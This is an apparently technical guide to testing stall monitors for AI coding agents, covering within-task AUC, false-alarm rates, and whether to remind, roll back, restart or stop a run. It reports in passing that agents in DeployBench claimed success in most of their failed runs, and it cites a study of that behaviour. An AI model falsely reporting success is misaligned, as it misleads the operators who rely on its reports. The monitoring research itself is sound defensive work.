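Excluding runs that fail the outcome check keeps many slow stalls out of the baseline. Some stalls remain, because an agent can stall for a while and still finish on time. The check also requires an outcome that someone can measure during the run, and the agent tracing a bug may not have one until its final edit.

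## Testing whether a monitor detects stalls or only hard tasks

Designers usually test a stall monitor by replaying recorded runs and checking whether failed runs get higher suspicion scores than successful ones. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks also tend to produce long runs full of errors, whether or not the agent gets stuck. A monitor can therefore rank runs well just by detecting hard tasks. Such a monitor helps someone decide which tasks to give an agent, but not whether to interrupt a run.

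### Run length depends on the task and the agent

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) studied three coding agents and found that failed runs were consistently longer and more variable than successful ones, so run length looked like a good sign of failure.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software bugs. Failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful runs on other bugs, but shorter than other agents' successful runs on the same bug.

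The second comparison controls for task difficulty but introduces differences between agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents succeed more often if they gather context before editing and test more afterwards, and these habits probably also make their runs longer. A fair test of a monitor has to compare repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task.

### Pooled and within-task AUC

Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, whatever the tasks. Within-task AUC compares only attempts by the same agent at the same task. The difference shows up with just two tasks and four runs:

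| Run | Task | Outcome | Monitor A (task difficulty only) | Monitor B (behaviour in the run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | success | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | easy | success | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | hard | success | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | hard | failure | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Monitor A gives the failed run a higher score than runs 1 and 2 and the same score as run 3. A tie counts as half, so its pooled AUROC is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Monitor B ranks the failed run above two of the three successes, so its pooled AUROC is 0.67. Within the hard task, monitor A gives both attempts the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5, while monitor B ranks them correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0. Monitor A therefore has the higher pooled AUROC, even though it would be useless for deciding which of the two attempts to interrupt.

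For many tasks, let $F_t$ and $S_t$ be the failed and successful attempts at task $t$, and $s_i$ the suspicion score of run $i$. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{i \in F_t} \sum_{j \in S_t} \left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]}{\sum_t |F_t|\,|S_t|},$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, contributes nothing. A task with three failures and two successes contributes six pairs.

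*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* splits pooled AUROC into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and agent, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the table above, $w$ is one third. In two collections of coding runs, each from a single model, $w$ was below 0.07%. With so small a share, raising a monitor's within-task AUC from 0.5 to 1.0 would add less than 0.0004 to its pooled AUROC if $A_{\text{cross}}$ stayed the same.

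The study also gives a real example of the gap. An agent tried to fix two bugs in the web framework Django ten times each, and fixed one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs without reading any of them.

### Early prediction within a task

*Continue or Restart?* applied this test to 147,002 coding runs from four combinations of model and harness. The main collection has 67,074 runs by one Qwen model in OpenHands. The predictors used only what a run had produced up to a fixed token count.

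| Predictor, on the main collection | Tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of other attempts at the task | none | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Text of the bug report and the first step | up to 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Counts of actions, errors and other features | 5,000 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| The same counts, later in the run | 20,000 | 0.61 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Counts, trained only on differences within a task | 20,000 | not given | 0.50 |
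| Fine-tuned language model | 20,000 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.50 |

The predictor in the first row does so well because the agent solved most tasks either almost always or almost never. Giving it the early action counts as well as the success rate left the pooled AUROC at 0.97.

The last two rows are evidence against the possibility that differences between tasks hid a weaker signal during training. The fifth predictor learned only by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The fine-tuned model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also trained on such pairs. Across 32,406 attempts, its within-task AUC had a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.51. Results were similar for tasks that the agent rarely, sometimes or usually solved.

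By 20,000 tokens, 87.5% of the active runs in the main collection had run a test, and about a third had edited code. Apparently, the fact that an agent has run a test does not show whether it learned anything from the test.

In the main collection, the within-task AUC of the action counts rose slightly later in the run, to 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still active. In the other three collections, it was still at chance at 40,000 tokens. Even a measure that requires the correct solution reached only 0.62. It is the share of the solution's changed sections that the agent's final edits overlap. Failed and successful attempts at the same bug can therefore edit much the same code and still differ in a detail that decides the outcome.

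### A second study, and weaker agents

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found the same pattern, but it is not fully independent of the first study. The two share an author (Wesley Assunção), a university and the main collection of 67,074 runs. On that collection, the second study's predictors had a within-task AUC of 0.49–0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.

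*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* also tested monitors built by others. EarlyEval, a system for stopping agents early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUC was 0.49–0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. Dubey's monitor had a pooled AUROC of 0.44–0.55 through the first thirty steps and later had a within-task AUC of 0.55–0.57.

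Linear probes on the activations of two open models barely beat chance at distinguishing bad runs from good runs of the same task, with an average AUC of 0.51. The same activations revealed almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on, which explains how a probe can detect hard tasks without detecting bad runs.

Other collections gave more encouraging results. On 80,036 runs by three older Llama models, within-task AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Short runs dropping out could explain part of this increase, but AUC still rose from 0.51 to 0.60 in a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns.

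In a third collection, which covers 17 models and ten domains, the within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The figures for individual models are rough because the collection has only about 1,000 usable pairs in total, but they fit Kumar and colleagues' finding that repetition revealed less about a stronger model's failures.

Many published detection rates come from comparing runs pooled across tasks. Kumar and colleagues compared failures on some desktop tasks with successes on others, so their monitor may have flagged some runs only because the task was hard. The risk is greater for Huang and colleagues because their test tasks also appeared in the training data, so their monitor could learn which tasks agents usually fail.

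### Why this does not rule out stall detection

Both studies tried to predict whether a run would eventually succeed, which is a different question from whether the agent is stalled now.

To see how much this matters, imagine a monitor that detects stalls perfectly. Suppose that at some point 40% of the attempts that will fail are stalled, but so are 30% of the attempts at the same tasks that will succeed. If the monitor gives every stalled run a score of 1 and every other run a score of 0, its within-task AUC for final success is

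$$0.5 + \frac{0.4 - 0.3}{2} = 0.55.$$

So a perfect stall monitor could look almost useless in these tests. The results show that the methods tested can't predict success well early on, but they don't rule out detecting stalls.

Timing also matters because many of the most expensive stalls have not begun at 20,000 tokens. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a monitor that raises no alarms for the first 20 steps. They trained it on intermediate progress as well as the final outcome, by replaying the agent's commands and running the official tests on its unfinished patches. With a target of mistakenly stopping 5% of successful runs, it saved 20.4% of the tokens on one model, compared with 11.4% for an alarm based only on the number of steps. This suggests that later behaviour contains information beyond run length, but the comparison pools tasks, so some of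 the advantage may still come from recognising hard ones.

*Continue or Restart?* adapted this monitor for the fine-tuned model in the table above, but left out the training on intermediate tests. It therefore did not test the part of the design that comes closest to measuring progress.

### Run length as a baseline

A new monitor should at least beat a count of steps or words. How hard that is can depend on the kind of task, as Naagarajan and Streif found in their 660 customer-service runs. They tested several signals separately on airline bookings and retail orders:

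| Signal | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Failing agents worked longer than successful ones on airline tasks, so a long transcript was a fairly good warning sign of failure. On retail tasks, failing agents gave up slightly sooner than successful ones finished, so an alarm for long transcripts would have misled the operator. The retail result is uncertain because only 18 retail runs succeeded.

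The activation distance measures how unusual the model's internal state is just before it acts. Let $h_t$ be the list of $d$ activations at step $t$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be their means and standard deviations over successful runs. The distance is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

where the division by $\sigma$ applies to each activation separately. A typical step from a successful run has a distance of about 1. The score for a run is its largest $z_t$, so one very unusual step is enough to make the run suspicious.

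The monitor's AUROC of 0.787 partly reflects run length, because a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.679. It was 0.624 on a separate set of runs without tool errors. The comparison also pools tasks within each domain, and in most of the failures the agent gave up early, so the result is weak evidence about stalls.

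The judge's 0.433 comes from one model and one prompt, but other judges have also performed poorly. Naagarajan and Streif cite *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studied agents that claim success after failing. None of its 25 combinations of judge and prompting strategy exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-bench. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. Keeping training and test tasks separate stops a classifier from memorising individual tasks, but the classifier may still learn what hard tasks look like.

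A baseline can also be too simple. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether features describing how an agent's steps depend on one another help to identify failed runs. On 376 coding runs, these features raised the AUROC by 0.147 over a baseline that assumed a linear relationship between run size and failure. The gain vanished (−0.005) when the baseline allowed a nonlinear relationship. The failed runs in this collection were the shorter ones, unlike in that of Majgaonkar and colleagues. A designer should therefore fit the length baseline to each set of tasks and allow it to be nonlinear.

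### Choosing the test runs

A better test starts with several attempts at each task by the agent that the monitor will watch. If the agent solves a task with probability $q$, the chance that $r$ independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r.$$

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks may therefore be more useful than two attempts at each of 250.

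The test set needs healthy runs on hard tasks, especially long successful runs with many errors or long stretches of reading. Without them, a monitor that flags every difficult run would appear to work. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging GPU programs, used rules to detect stagnation and found it in 85–98% of failed runs, depending on the model, mostly because the same error persisted over several attempts. But this analysis covered only failed runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate. That rate could be high, since 36 of the 50 successful coding runs that Li and colleagues examined also repeated an error.

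The test should use stalls that arise naturally. Dubey's monitor did much better on injected failures than on natural ones. An injected fault can also leave an artificial trace. For example, Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real coding runs by altering the recorded links between steps, and a trivial check for impossible links found every altered link. They did not treat results on these faults as evidence of how well a method detects real failures.

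Natural stalls take longer to collect, and the people who label them need a rule that does not depend on the monitor's own signals. If they call a run stalled whenever it repeats three calls, a monitor that uses the same rule will get a perfect score by definition. They should read the whole run and ask whether later steps brought the goal closer. It would also help to hide the final outcome from them where possible, so they don't label every failed run as stalled.

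### Marking the onset

Measuring detection delay requires knowing when each stall began, which can be hard to determine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own account to Alex Turner, sent the question to somebody else and waited. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it had received no reply.

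The first mistake was the change of name, but the stall began after the misdirected message. From then on, waiting could not bring an answer, because Alex had never received the question. Even a good monitor will take a few turns to raise an alarm here, since an agent that had asked the right person would also wait that long.

The visible consequences of a mistake often appear long after it. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared much later. In 37 of 88 runs with human labels, the model placed the error before the step that people had marked as decisive. The model may have misplaced some errors, but the labels also differ because the earliest cause of a failure can come before the decisive mistake. The start of a stall can be a third step, separate from both.

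For a stall monitor, the label should mark the first step after which the agent stopped getting closer to its goal. If two annotators disagree by ten steps, evaluators can report the monitor's delay from each labeled step, because an average would suggest more precision than the labels have.

### Scoring the alarms

The designer should choose the threshold on one set of tasks, measure performance on another, and count false alarms per run, not per step. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which studies failures in the training of language models, offers a useful design. Each monitor may raise only one alarm per run, and its threshold allows one false alarm per five healthy runs. A missed failure counts as zero computing time saved.

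The detection delay should also account for missed stalls. One way is to count a missed stall as lasting until the end of the run. Another is to report the share of stalls caught within 10, 20 and 50 steps of onset.

A monitor's scores must use only information available when each score is made. Some tests evaluate a monitor after 25% of each run, but nobody knows during a run when it has reached that point. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* measured the effect on Automata, a monitor that models an agent's behaviour as transitions between states. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% point, but 0.57 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of the run visible. Much of the difference came from the run's final length, which the 25% point reveals.

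Within-task comparison can then use stalls as the label instead of final failure. Suppose the two agents at step 40, one tracing a bug and the other lost in unrelated code, are working on the same bug. The monitor should give the lost agent the higher score. Repeating this comparison for every pair of a stalled and a healthy attempt at the same task and step gives a within-task AUC for stalls. Task difficulty and elapsed steps can't raise this AUC, because both are the same for the two attempts in each pair.

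To check the calculation, the designer can shuffle the labels among the attempts at each task. The within-task AUC should then fall to about 0.5. When *Continue or Restart?* shuffled final outcomes this way, the AUC deviated from 0.5 in one of its four collections, and the paper drew a weaker conclusion from that collection.

Small tests can easily miss a real effect. One analysis in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* used 142 tasks with mixed outcomes, which was enough to reliably detect a within-task AUC of about 0.554 or higher. Detecting an AUC of 0.53 would take about 460 tasks, because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks.

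### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that passes such a test can produce mostly false alarms if stalls are rare. Suppose that 5% of runs stall, the monitor catches 70% of stalls, and it flags 5% of healthy runs. In 1,000 runs, it catches 35 of the 50 stalls and flags about 48 of the 950 healthy runs. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.05}{0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 42\%.$$

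If only 1% of runs stall, precision drops to 12%. For 80% of alarms to be correct when 5% of runs stall, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1% of healthy runs while still catching 70% of stalls.

Test sets often contain so many failures that they hide how many of a monitor's alarms would be false if failures were rare. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that combined activation distance with tool errors and a text signal. On 165 runs, of which 87% failed, the detector caught 63% of failures with false alarms limited to 10% of the runs that didn't fail, and 98% of its alarms were right. They calculated that, with the same rates, only 25% of alarms would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

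Task difficulty also makes the average false-alarm rate misleading. Suppose that a fifth of the 1,000 runs are on hard tasks and that stalls are equally common on all tasks. If the monitor flags 17% of healthy runs on hard tasks and 2% of the others, it still flags 5% of healthy runs overall. On hard tasks, it raises about 32 false alarms and catches 7 stalls, so only 18% of its alarms are right, compared with 65% on the other tasks. The test should therefore report false alarms separately for hard tasks, where operators are most likely to rely on the monitor and its alarms are most likely to be wrong.

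## Deciding whether to warn, repair, restart or stop

If only 42% of a monitor's alarms are right, ending the run at every alarm would interrupt more healthy runs than stalled ones. The same alarms may be good enough to trigger a reminder, because a healthy agent usually loses little by reading one. The choice of response should therefore depend on how much work it would destroy if the alarm were false and how likely it is to help a stalled agent.

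### What each response destroys

| Response | What is lost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Nothing |
| Run an outside check on a copy of the work | The cost of the check |
| Remind the agent | Some space in the context, and sometimes a good line of reasoning |
| Roll back a few steps | The work since the checkpoint |
| Restart with saved work | The agent's conversation and reasoning, but not its edits |
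| Restart from nothing | All the work so far |
| Stop | All the work so far, and any chance of success |

A reminder can make a strong agent less likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues, who built FailFast-RestartSmart, also tested SWE-PRM, in which Claude Sonnet 4 looks for mistakes in a coding agent's run and sends it feedback. The feedback raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of a 27-billion-parameter one from 66.6% to 63.4%. A short notice about a repeated call is probably safer than advice on how to solve the task, because it interferes less.

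A reminder could ask the agent to read the log before trying again. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on setting up published research software on fresh machines. After a command failed, agents in successful runs read logs or changed the command 53% of the time, compared with 36% in failed runs. Agents in failed runs more often kept waiting or retrying (57% against 41%). This is only a correlation, and one model accounts for about 85% of the waiting and retrying.

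### When a restart pays

A harness should restart a run only if a new attempt is more likely to succeed within the remaining budget than the current one. An alarm is evidence about the current attempt, but provides little evidence about a new one.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, express this rule as a formula. Consider many attempts at one task, of which a share $q$ would succeed if left alone. The monitor flags a share $\tau$ of the attempts that would fail and a share $\varphi$ of those that would succeed. The harness replaces each flagged attempt with a fresh one, which has a probability $p$ of succeeding in the remaining budget. The success rate then changes by

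$$G = (1-q)\,\tau\,p - q\,\varphi\,(1-p).$$

The first term counts the failures that a restart rescues, and the second counts the successes that it loses.

If a monitor flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes on a task that half of attempts solve, it classifies 90% of attempts correctly, whatever the value of $p$. The formula becomes $G = 0.5p - 0.05$. If fresh attempts never succeed in the remaining budget, restarting flagged attempts lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. If fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, restarting raises the success rate by 35 points.

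Restarting is worthwhile if $p$ is greater than the share of flagged attempts that would have succeeded without a restart, which is 10% in this example. For the looping runs that Chen and colleagues studied, that share was about 40%. Restarting at every loop would have been worthwhile only if fresh attempts at the same tasks had succeeded more than 40% of the time within the remaining budget.

A long unfinished run is a reason to restart if the agent solves the task either quickly or never, but a reason to wait if it usually solves the task late. The run can look identical in both cases, so elapsed time alone isn't enough to decide between restarting and waiting.

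Jain and Vedam found both patterns on the same tasks. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash five attempts each at seven bugs in SymPy, with 30 model calls per attempt. They calculated what would have happened if the harness had restarted every unfinished attempt after 16 calls, leaving 14 for the replacement. DeepSeek's success rate would have dropped from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its solutions came after call 16. Luna's would have risen from 82.9% to 85.1%, but the whole gain came from one unfinished attempt at one bug. On 12 further bugs, restarting after 16 calls brought no gain.

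The decision is easier when the current attempt has already ended. On four harder bugs, Luna often produced three invalid tool calls in a row, which ended the run. Jain and Vedam calculated that using the leftover calls for a new attempt would have raised the success rate from 5% to 9%. That estimate rests on a single success in 20 attempts, but the logic is sound because the ended run could no longer succeed.

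### Cold restarts under a shared budget

A cold restart starts over from nothing. *Continue or Restart?* tested cold restarts by replaying its recorded coding runs under a shared token budget. If an agent has used 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget, for example, a restart leaves 55,000 for the replacement. A replacement that needs 50,000 tokens succeeds, for a total of 70,000, but one that needs 60,000 runs out, even though it would have fit within the budget as a first attempt.

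In the replay, a predictor scored each run when it reached 20,000 tokens, using the bug report and counts of the agent's early actions. One policy stopped every run that scored below the median and replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same bug, averaging the results over all available attempts. For comparison, a second policy stopped the same share of runs at random.

| Agent | Continue | Restart the low scorers | Restart at random |
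|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands | 46.15% | 41.53% | 41.99% |
| Qwen3.5 in SWE-agent | 28.71% | 20.66% | 18.68% |
| Qwen3.5 in OpenHands | 27.19% | 20.16% | 19.39% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | 41.05% | 35.76% | 36.42% |

Continuing solved the most bugs in all four settings and also used fewer tokens. With SWE-agent, for example, it used an average of 68,100 tokens, compared with 69,900 for restarting the low scorers. A replacement has to explore the code again, which uses up the tokens that stopping early was supposed to save.

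The predictor beat random restarts in two settings, by up to 2 percentage points. Almost all of this gain came from stopping runs on hard bugs, where there were fewer successes to lose. Its choice between attempts at the same bug changed the success rate by −0.11 to +0.24 points, which fits the near-chance early prediction described above. Someone who compared this monitor only with random restarts could have concluded that it was worth deploying.

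The study repeated the replay for both restart policies, with four budgets from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens and seven thresholds. In 216 of the 224 configurations, continuing solved more bugs or used fewer tokens than restarting, and was no worse on the other measure. Seven configurations were ties. In the last one, restarting solved an extra 0.003% of the bugs but used 376 more tokens per run.

These were cold restarts early in the run, and the predictor barely distinguished good attempts from bad ones at the same bug. A flagged attempt was therefore about as promising as a new one and had already used 20,000 tokens to explore the problem, so continuing would likely work better than restarting. The replay does not cover an agent that has already made the same failing call 50 times.

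### Restarting with the earlier edits

FailFast-RestartSmart keeps the code changes from a stopped run, the part most likely to be useful. When the monitor raises an alarm, the harness lets the agent finish its current edit and waits until five steps have passed without another edit. It then saves the changes and starts a new attempt with an empty conversation and the original code. The new agent can inspect, apply or ignore the saved changes, which the prompt describes as unverified. Wang and colleagues did not pass on a written summary of the stopped run because they found that such summaries led the new attempt into the same faulty reasoning.

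They tested this on 100 bugs with five runs each, using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a threshold meant to flag 25% of successful runs. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for cold restarts after the same alarms. Their percentages imply the following counts for the 194 runs that the monitor stopped:

| Outcome | Cold restart | Restart with saved edits |
|---|---|---|
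| Rescued, out of 114 runs that would have failed | 23 | 33 |
| Lost, out of 80 runs that would have succeeded | 22 | 7 |
| Net gain | 1 | 26 |

Cold restarts rescued many runs but lost almost as many. Saving the edits led to 10 more rescues and 15 fewer losses, so most of the benefit came from making false alarms less harmful. The harness lost 7 of the 80 successes when it waited for the agent to finish its edit, compared with 15 when it cut the run off at the alarm.

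To achieve this improvement, the agent used 43.8% more tokens than without any monitor, which raised the number of tokens per solved bug by about a third. Each new attempt received a full budget, while *Continue or Restart?* gave replacements only what was left, so the two results are compatible. With two other models, saved edits beat cold restarts by a smaller margin of 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

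It may be important to let a restarted agent choose whether to keep its earlier edits. Jain and Vedam tested a harness that erased the conversation after three invalid tool calls in a row but left all the files as they were, so the agent had to continue from its old edits, right or wrong. None of 20 attempts succeeded, against one of 20 without the intervention, and the average cost rose by 57%. The agent almost never solved these tasks anyway, so this is weak evidence against keeping files. It does show that clearing the conversation can remove a visible symptom without helping, since invalid calls no longer ended any run, but every attempt continued until it reached the call limit.

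### Trying alternatives without giving up the first attempt

If the budget is large enough, the harness can pause an attempt and compare it with others before deciding which to continue. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for coding agents. The agent makes several partial attempts at fixing a bug, and a judge model writes criteria for that task and scores every attempt against them. The harness extends the best attempts and drops any continuation that scores lower than the point it branched from.

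With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the selected attempt solved 71.4% of bugs, compared with 64.5% for a random attempt. The method used about eight times as many tokens as a single attempt, which may be reasonable for a valuable task but is a poor way to reduce the cost of stalls.

The gain suggests that unfinished attempts contain some information about which will succeed, although simple predictors predict this poorly. A judge that compares several attempts may detect differences that action counts don't capture. Part of the gain may also come from the search itself, since it gives the agent several chances to continue from a promising point.

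### Rolling back and naming the error

A rollback returns the agent to an earlier step and discards only what came after it. Dubey tested this on the runs where an agent had to report a total. If the total or the required tool calls failed the outside checks described earlier, the harness returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue.

A second try can succeed by luck, so Dubey compared five kinds of hint with a rollback that gave no hint. The test covered 55 wrong runs, with three repeats of each. The table shows the no-hint control and four of the hints.

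| What the agent receives after the rollback | Wrong runs recovered |
|---|---|
| No hint | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general request to check the work again | 36% |
| The full finding, including the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

After Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons, the only message that clearly beat the control was the name of the failed check. Agents recovered no more often when they received the full finding than when they received only the name, even though the full finding contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

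Across all 120 runs, telling the agent which check had failed raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. This broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them. A statistical monitor would probably do worse, since it would also flag some healthy agents and make them redo good work.

The repairs in that trial corrected wrong answers, not stalls. Dubey also ran a smaller test, with 25 live runs and five types of injected failure, in which the monitor's own alarms triggered the repair. The repair worked well only for abrupt changes of goal, where four of five runs recovered. A broken tool returned the same bad result on every retry, and rolling back did not fix loops. For those failures, the harness could only end the run sooner and pass the problem on. It stopped looping agents at step 10 instead of step 30, but this solved no tasks.

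Rolling back is harder outside a test environment, because restoring the conversation does not undo an email the agent has sent or a record it has deleted. The harness has to restore the files and records as well, and some actions cannot be undone. It makes sense to save a checkpoint before each irreversible action.

### Hard limits

Since no monitor catches every stall, a harness also needs a hard limit on time, steps or cost. Reaching the limit doesn't prove the run has failed. In *DeployBench*, a hidden test examined the machine's final state after every run, however it ended. Each of the five models attempted 51 tasks, with time limits of 10 to 60 minutes.

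| How the run ended | Successful runs, GPT-5.3-Codex | Successful runs, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped by itself | 19 of 31 | 59 of 161 |
| Time limit | 7 of 16 | 13 of 65 |
| Step limit | 0 of 4 | 2 of 29 |

A harness that counted every timeout as a failure would have misclassified 7 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 26 successes. In those runs, the agent may have finished the installation and still been testing it when time ran out, much as coding agents often keep working after they have a correct patch.

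The agents' decisions to stop were also unreliable. Of the 161 runs that agents ended themselves, 102 had failed, and the agent reported success in 60 of those. The harness should run the same outcome check at the end of every run, whether the agent stopped or hit a limit.

The right limit depends on the model, as the 16-call rule showed. Past successful runs are the best guide, but if an old limit cut some runs short, past runs won't show what a higher limit would achieve. Jain and Vedam tested a higher limit by giving Luna 60 calls on four bugs that it had failed to solve in 30. The only success in 20 attempts came at call 17, within the original limit, so doubling the limit gained nothing. However, 20 attempts are too few to rule out occasional late successes.

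Before a run reaches its limit, stopping it makes sense if continuing would cost more than its expected benefit. Suppose a solved bug is worth \$20 and the rest of the run would cost \$2. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. The same calculation applies to a fresh attempt, using that attempt's cost and chance of success. If neither is worthwhile, the harness should save the work and stop.

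### Matching the response to the evidence

A harness can usually begin with a mild response and move to a stronger one if nothing improves. For example, Fan and colleagues' harness responds to repeated calls with a reminder before it ends the run. A harness can skip the mild responses when there is evidence that a tool is broken, which a reminder can't fix, or that the task is finished and needs no further steps.

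| Evidence | First response | If the problem persists |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicion score crosses its threshold, with no other sign of trouble | Log the alarm and run an outside check | Send a short reminder |
| The agent makes no durable change for a long time, but its steps vary | Log it and let the agent work | Run an outside check, and rely on the hard limit |
| One tool call takes far longer than usual | Check whether the job is advancing | Interrupt the call, but keep the run |
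| The same call keeps returning the same result | Name the repeated call in a reminder | Save the edits, then restart if the remaining budget allows a full attempt |
| An outside check finds a specific error | Roll back and name the failed check | Hand the task to a person |
| The work is far behind schedule and the agent's behaviour has changed | Save the edits and estimate the chances of a fresh attempt | Restart with the saved edits, or stop |
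| The agent's process crashes with budget left | Restart with the saved work | Stop and report the crash |
| A tool is broken or a permission is missing | Pause the run and tell a person | Stop |
| The run reaches its time or step limit | Check the final state of the work | Save anything useful and stop |
| The outcome check already passes | Accept the work and end the run | – |
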